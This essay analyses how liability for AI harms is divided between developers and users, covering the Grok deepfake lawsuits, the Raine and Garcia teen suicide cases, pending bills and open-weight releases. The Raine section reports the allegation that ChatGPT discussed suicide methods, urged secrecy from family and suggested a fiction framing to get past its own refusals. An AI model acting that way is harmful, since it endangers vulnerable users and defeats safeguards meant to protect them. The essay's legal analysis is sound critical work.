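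American courts have mostly dealt with procedure. The woman in South Carolina filed a class action in California on 23 January as lead plaintiff. A judge let the plaintiffs stay anonymous in July (Kim, 2026, *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*), and xAI tried to move the case to Texas (KQED, *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*). Three teenagers from Tennessee have sued separately. Their case could test Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what users post (Miller, 2026, *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*). The protection applies to content that somebody else provides. A user provides the photograph and the request, but Grok makes the new picture, so xAI has a weaker claim to immunity than a site that only hosts it.

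In Minnesota, xAI is challenging a state law that fines providers up to $500,000 each time someone accesses a sexual deepfake made with their service. The company argues that the law violates free speech and is so broad that it covers images of shirtless men and a satirical picture of two politicians as sumo wrestlers. On 4 September Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the law because xAI had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. He called the constitutional questions complex and left them for later.

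The British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January and can fine it up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. In October it reached the stage of deciding whether X had broken the law, but had not yet decided. Its powers depend on where an image appears. The law firm Katten explains that AI content users share on a social network counts as user-generated content, whereas some chatbots that interact only with their own user fall outside the law. Ofcom (2026) has acknowledged these limits. Jess Asato, a British MP, instead asked the High Court in July to order xAI to build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*).

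The European Commission had not finished its own investigation when Vergnolle (2026) reviewed the case on 3 December in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*. The Digital Services Act requires X to identify and reduce the risks of its service. Vergnolle found that X had not assessed Grok in any of its three annual risk reports, and that in one it had classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The reports are relevant to whether the misuse was foreseeable, because a company can't use its failure to look for risks as an excuse. Vergnolle also cites reporting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

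### Raine and Garcia: when the user is the one harmed

Blaming the user is harder when the user is a child who has died. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2024 and later told it about his suicidal thoughts. He died in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. According to their complaint, ChatGPT discussed methods with him, discouraged him from letting his family see the signs and offered to help write a note. They also say that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but that nothing ended the conversations.

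OpenAI answered in November 2025 that its chatbot did not cause the death. To the extent that the death had a cause, it blamed Raine's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. Its terms barred people under 18 from using the service without a parent's permission, and barred everyone from using it for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. OpenAI also said that Raine had been suicidal for years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

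The causation argument is the serious part of this defence, because the parents must show that a safer chatbot would probably have changed what happened, and his history makes that difficult. The misuse argument is much weaker. OpenAI could evidently foresee these conversations, because it had written rules and trained filters specifically for them. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations each week with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

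The other breaches of the terms don't help OpenAI much either. It did not check users' ages when Raine signed up. He did get past refusals by saying that his questions were for a story, but according to the complaint ChatGPT had suggested this. It is also strange to blame a suicidal teenager for breaking a rule against self-harm. Unlike a forger, who chooses to harm somebody else, he is the person the safeguard exists to protect, and his breach shows that it was needed.

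Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, spent months in role play with a Character.AI chatbot modelled on a character from *Game of Thrones*, and died in February 2024. He had not obviously broken the rules, since the app is designed for role play. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google, which had close ties to it.

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of Garcia's case. She was not prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was constitutionally protected speech. She allowed claims about defects in the app's design, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not claims about the ideas its characters expressed. This distinction is close to the reasoning in *Lemmon v. Snap*. Character.AI stopped minors from having open-ended chats that November. In January 2026, it and Google agreed to settle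 with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, so no jury decided whether the design had caused the death.

More families have sued since. In October 2026 the legal group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more cases against OpenAI, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

### Bills and laws that divide responsibility

Legislators have proposed nearly every possible division between developers and users.

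| Measure | Status | Effect on responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 3444 | Bill from 2026 | Shields developers of the largest models from liability for mass deaths or billion-dollar damage, unless they acted intentionally or recklessly, if they publish safety reports |
| RISE Act | US Senate bill from 2025 | Shields developers when a doctor, lawyer or other professional relies on a faulty answer, if they document the model's limits |
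| AI LEAD Act | US Senate bill from 2025 | Treats AI systems as products, lets victims sue developers and restricts contract terms that waive liability |
| California AB 316 | In force since January 2026 | Stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from blaming its autonomy for the harm |
| EU nudification ban | In force since 2 December 2026 | Bans systems that lack adequate safeguards against making sexual images without consent |

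The RISE Act is easier to justify than the Illinois bill, which OpenAI supported. The Act puts the cost of careless dosing on the clinic, as in the example above, and the developer earns its protection by telling professionals where the model fails. But the Act would be unfair to the patient if the developer had known about a dangerous fault and could have fixed it cheaply. The Illinois bill would excuse a merely careless developer in the worst disasters, where no user could pay the victims. Publishing a report is a weak substitute for taking care, since X published three reports that never assessed Grok.

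The AI LEAD Act would restrict waivers much as the EU's product liability directive does. It would also make businesses that deploy a model liable if they substantially change or deliberately misuse it. California's AB 316 bars developers from using an argument like Air Canada's, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Developers can still argue that someone else was at fault or that they could not have foreseen the harm.

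Sharing responsibility also requires a rule for users who can't pay. Suppose a jury in California finds a user 80% responsible for a harm and the developer 20%. The victim is owed $1 million for lost earnings and $1 million for distress, and the user has no money. Under the state's usual rule, the developer may have to pay all of the lost earnings but only 20% of the damages for distress, a total of $1.2 million. If it had to pay only its share of everything, it would owe $400,000. Provisions like this in AI bills rarely get attention, but they matter more to many victims than how responsibility is divided.

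The EU ban avoids the question of how to divide responsibility by regulating the product before anyone misuses it. A company that breaks the ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its annual turnover (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). A fine that large could also make rushing a launch unprofitable in the race table, provided companies expect to pay it, which they may not yet. *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament were worried that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper framework for enforcing the ban. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed a new ban at all when it had not finished enforcing its existing rules.

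### Whom the public blames

In a 2023 survey of American voters for the AI Policy Institute, a group that campaigns for regulation, roughly seven in ten said that AI companies should be liable for harms from the technology they create, and about one in ten disagreed. But the question did not mention users who break the rules, so the survey can't show how voters would divide the blame between a company and such a user.

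In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), an experiment on self-driving cars, Awad and colleagues described fatal crashes in which a person and a machine shared control. When only one of them had made an error, people blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both had, people blamed the machine less. If people judge chatbots the same way, a jury may be more lenient toward a developer than the polls imply. But a driver who fails to brake is careless, not malicious, and people may react differently to someone who uses a model to make fake nude images of a colleague.

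A better survey would describe one incident, ask people to divide 100 points of blame among the user, the developer and the platform, and then change one fact at a time, such as whether the developer had received complaints or whether the user had to trick the model. The public's answers would help predict what juries will do, though they wouldn't settle who ought to be responsible.

### Whether liability would end open weights

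Developers who publish a model's weights have the most to fear from liability for misuse, because they give up control of the copies. If they had to pay for every crime committed with a downloaded model, no insurer would cover them at a reasonable price.

Developers who release a model for free also receive little of the benefit. Suppose a free model does $200 million of good and $30 million of harm a year, and earns its developer $5 million. The release is worthwhile for society, but a developer who had to pay for all the harm would lose $25 million a year and would keep the model private. A company that sells hosted access is in a better position because it can charge for more of the good it does. Full liability would therefore fall hardest on universities and small firms, and could leave the largest companies with even more control.

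This is a good argument against full liability, but responsibility can instead follow the control each party keeps. Before release, the developer chooses the training data and can leave out sexual images so the model is bad at making them. It can also test how easily someone could remove the safeguards. After release, a company that runs a copy on its own computers controls the filters, and someone who retrains a copy to undress people in photos is responsible for that version. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, contained rules of this kind. It would have required developers to be able to shut down the copies they controlled, but not other copies. A company that spent more than $10 million retraining a model on a large scale would have taken over the developer's duties for the retrained model.

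A developer fully controls the decision to publish a model's weights, so a court can judge that decision on what the developer knew at the time. Holding developers responsible only for what they still control after release would reward recklessness. xAI, for example, could have published the weights of Grok's image editor instead of running it on X, then said it had no control over what followed. If a developer's own tests showed that a hobbyist could remove the safeguards in an afternoon and that the model was good at undressing people in images, the misuse was foreseeable and would have been easiest to prevent before release. If the tests were careful and a new technique defeated the safeguards two years later, the developer should not be held liable.

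Courts may soon have to consider this, because a class action against xAI now also names Stability AI, which published the weights of its image generator Stable Diffusion, according to Lieff Cabraser's *Mark P. Chalos Featured on FOX13 Memphis* (2026). Even a sensible ruling would leave some victims with nobody to sue, when the person who ran the model on a laptop is anonymous and the developer was careful. A small levy on companies that sell AI services could pay for a fund to compensate these victims.
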